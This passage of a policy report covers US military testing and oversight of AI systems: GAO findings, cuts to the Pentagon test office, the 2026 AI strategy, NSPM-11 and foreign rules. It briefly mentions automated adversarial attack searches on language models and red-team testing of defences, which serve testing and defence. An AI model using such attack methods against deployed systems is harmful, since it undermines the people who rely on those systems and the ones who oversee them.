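Developmental testing of AI has no equivalent manual, but there is a guidebook on AI-enabled systems. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates it to 27 February 2025, a month after a separate guidebook on testing software during continuous development. The Pentagon's research office wrote the AI guidebook partly to avoid "costly rework", which gives programme managers a reason to follow it voluntarily.

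The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, issued in February 2026, prescribes procedures and assigns responsibilities for finding cyber weaknesses while engineers can still change a design. Engineers must follow these procedures, but an adversarial search of an AI model is only recommended.

The department's rules for responsible AI are also advice. They began as a 2021 memorandum with six tenets, covering matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on them on 14 October 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, lists the main findings:

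- The division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026.
- The department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its implementation plan by April 2026.
- The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said its requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so these answers can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole department. But they show that some teams had not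 settled who would monitor the system after fielding, which is when a new enemy trick would first appear.

### The Pentagon test office since May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon test office to drop any function the law did not require and to cut its staff. Military Times, drawing on GAO's findings, reports that he reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. In his memorandum he projected savings of $300 million a year. By September 2025 the office had grown back to 45 posts.

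The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The cuts don't explain all of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two. That ratio is rough, because the posts include administrative staff and leave out military officers.

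GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) reports that officials who follow individual programmes said they had been given more of them to cover, some in fields they did not know. They said this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support was interrupted.

GAO found no case in which a faulty weapon had got through. Such a case would be hard to find this early, because an undocumented fault appears only when the weapon fails in use. The officials GAO interviewed had a personal interest in the size of their office, but their complaint about expertise is specific enough to check.

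Two of the office's losses directly affect testing against adaptive opponents. Military Times reports gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, the field in which enemies in Ukraine have adapted fastest. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies. But it set up a new cyber unit, which filled its posts faster than most of the office, so it has kept some capacity to test against the kind of attack most likely to reach an AI model through a network.

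In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster buying route that skips some of the usual steps. The office's staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes.

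The office has never had the power to forbid a fielding. It can hold up a major programme by refusing to approve the test plan, but the Secretary and Congress may go ahead despite an unfavourable report. Its influence therefore depends on staff who understand the system well enough to write a report that is hard to dismiss.

### The January strategy and the June memorandum

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also called for the department to start using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their public release.

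The board cannot waive the law that requires an initial operational test for a major programme. On paper it could waive much of the rest, including Manual 5000.101's requirements for withheld data and AI attacks, because those rest on the department's own authority. The manual already excludes frontier models because they are generative AI, so the board would hardly need to waive anything in it for them. The models the Pentagon wants fastest therefore have the fewest binding AI test procedures.

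Thirty days is enough for some serious testing. An automated adaptive search for attacks on a language model, like the one Nasr and colleagues ran, can make hundreds of attempts without troops or a range. It takes longer to arrange a wargame in which a staff uses the model against a red cell that has studied it. A programme could run the search before releasing the model to users and hold the wargame afterwards, provided that someone could still withdraw the model.

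On 5 June, President Trump replaced a Biden administration memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The new memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It also calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

Readers have disagreed about which instruction matters more. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* stresses the testing clause and calls it a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving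 Americans exposed.

The President gave officials 120 days to speed up the purchase of new models and to submit standard test methods, so both are due in early October. He also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. There seem to be no public reports that the department has issued the update. The memorandum also proposes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and suggests joint red-team exercises with AI companies.

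Under its unusually demanding definition, a robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is stricter than an assurance case that covers performance only within a defined scope. But the testing clause does not specify who must test, and it gives nobody the power to refuse fielding. Officials could satisfy it with a red team led by a skilled outsider or with the manufacturer's own benchmark.

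Later orders put more pressure on people who refuse approval. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons and sensors. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

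Some of these rules suit an adaptive enemy well. A time-limited approval forces someone to look again, and a signed refusal makes it possible to ask later who was right. Other rules are written as if the threat does not change. Officials must use test results from another service to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat, and a service may repeat a safety review only if a material change creates new risk. If an enemy drone crew learns to avoid a jammer, last month's test results can become worthless even though the jammer is the same. Testers would then have to argue that the threat has changed.

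The Pentagon is also moving authority over uncrewed systems to new organisations. A memorandum of 30 September, known as Project Agincourt, plans a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office leading the work may influence testing priorities for several years. A Senate draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Each service already has its own test agency, so testing inside a command would not be entirely new. But it matters whether the testers would report to the officer buying the drones or, like the services' test agencies, to someone else.

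### Speed and independence

Hegseth argued for speed when he reformed the buying system in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers fight with old drones while they wait for perfect ones. If enemies in Ukraine can counter a system within one to three months, a year-long test may certify equipment the enemy already knows how to beat. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, ask whether the Pentagon's buying routes, even after modernisation, can keep pace with AI systems that depend on changing data and models.

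Advocates of speed also argue that militaries learn more from using a system in the field than from testing it on a range. Real enemies try things that no tester thought of, and soldiers find faults that the manufacturer's tests missed, such as the overheating drones at Fort Irwin. This is a strong argument, but it depends on someone noticing the failures, and some of the officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would be monitoring the systems.

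Supporters of independent testing argue that the enemy will look for weaknesses even if testers don't, and may save any it finds for an offensive. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging". Supporters can also cite the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested as evidence that developers misjudge their own work.

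A hypothetical example shows when each side has the better case. Suppose the enemy has learned to beat the helicopter's current software, which now finds 44 per cent of trucks. An update meant for the next 13 weeks should find 80 per cent, but it may have a flaw that the enemy exploits from the first day, which would reduce the share to 30 per cent. The army can field the update at once, hold it for a one-week test that catches half of such flaws, or hold it for a five-week test that catches all of them. Units fly the old software during testing, and the manufacturer repairs any flaw the test finds without further delay. The table gives the average share of trucks found over the 13 weeks.

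| Chance that the update has the flaw | Field at once | One-week test | Five-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.5% | 76.1% | 66.2% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 71.5% | 66.2% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 66.2% |

Fielding at once is best if the chance of a flaw is below about 10 per cent, and the long test is best only if the chance is above about 48 per cent. The short test is best in between, which is a reason to have a small red team that can start testing the day an update arrives.

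The calculation favours speed because it counts only trucks found. It leaves out the harm to a company that walks into an ambush because the helicopter reported a clear road. It also favours testing, by assuming that the long test finds every flaw. For a weapon that could kill civilians after a false detection, an average would be the wrong measure altogether.

The decision to field an update depends on how likely it is to have a flaw. A programme manager who wants the update in service will tend to estimate a low chance, while a tester whose job is to find faults may estimate a high one. Test records from earlier updates would help by showing how many had serious flaws, but an army that fields every version immediately won't have those records.

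Independent testing also need not be slow. Most of the delay comes from booking ranges, collecting data and negotiating access to the model, and all three take the programme's own testers just as long. An outside team that already has the model's weights, has 40 hours to test it and can report directly to the official who signs the approval would add about a week. Cutting the number of independent testers may well lengthen the wait, because each remaining tester would have more programmes to test.

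### Rules outside the United States

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It requires projects to assess their ethical risks and to seek higher-level approval when those risks are greater. Each major defence organisation must also name a senior officer responsible for AI. This makes a named person responsible for each approval, which the American tenets don't do. But the officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and Britain doesn't appear to have an office quite like the Pentagon's test office, which must by law report its findings to Congress.

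NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and the ability to switch a system off. Its revised 2024 strategy calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. Members buy most of their own equipment, so NATO can offer standards and facilities but can't stop a member from fielding a system. Shared testing could still help against an adaptive enemy, because a trick that beats one member's vehicle detector may well beat another's.

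China has published more about principles than about test procedures. Its 2022 paper for United Nations talks classed autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they were lethal, acted without any human control, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and kept learning on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. That makes the category very narrow. China doesn't seem to have published a counterpart to Manual 5000.101. Its blue forces have defeated visiting brigades, which suggests that its army values a hard opponent in training, but doesn't show whether those forces also test AI before fielding.

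International law adds little for now. More than 120 countries discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 but did not agree on binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Nearly 100 of them wanted such rules quickly, but the forum requires consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which may be voluntary. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for draft binding rules within a year, including a ban on using autonomous weapons against people.
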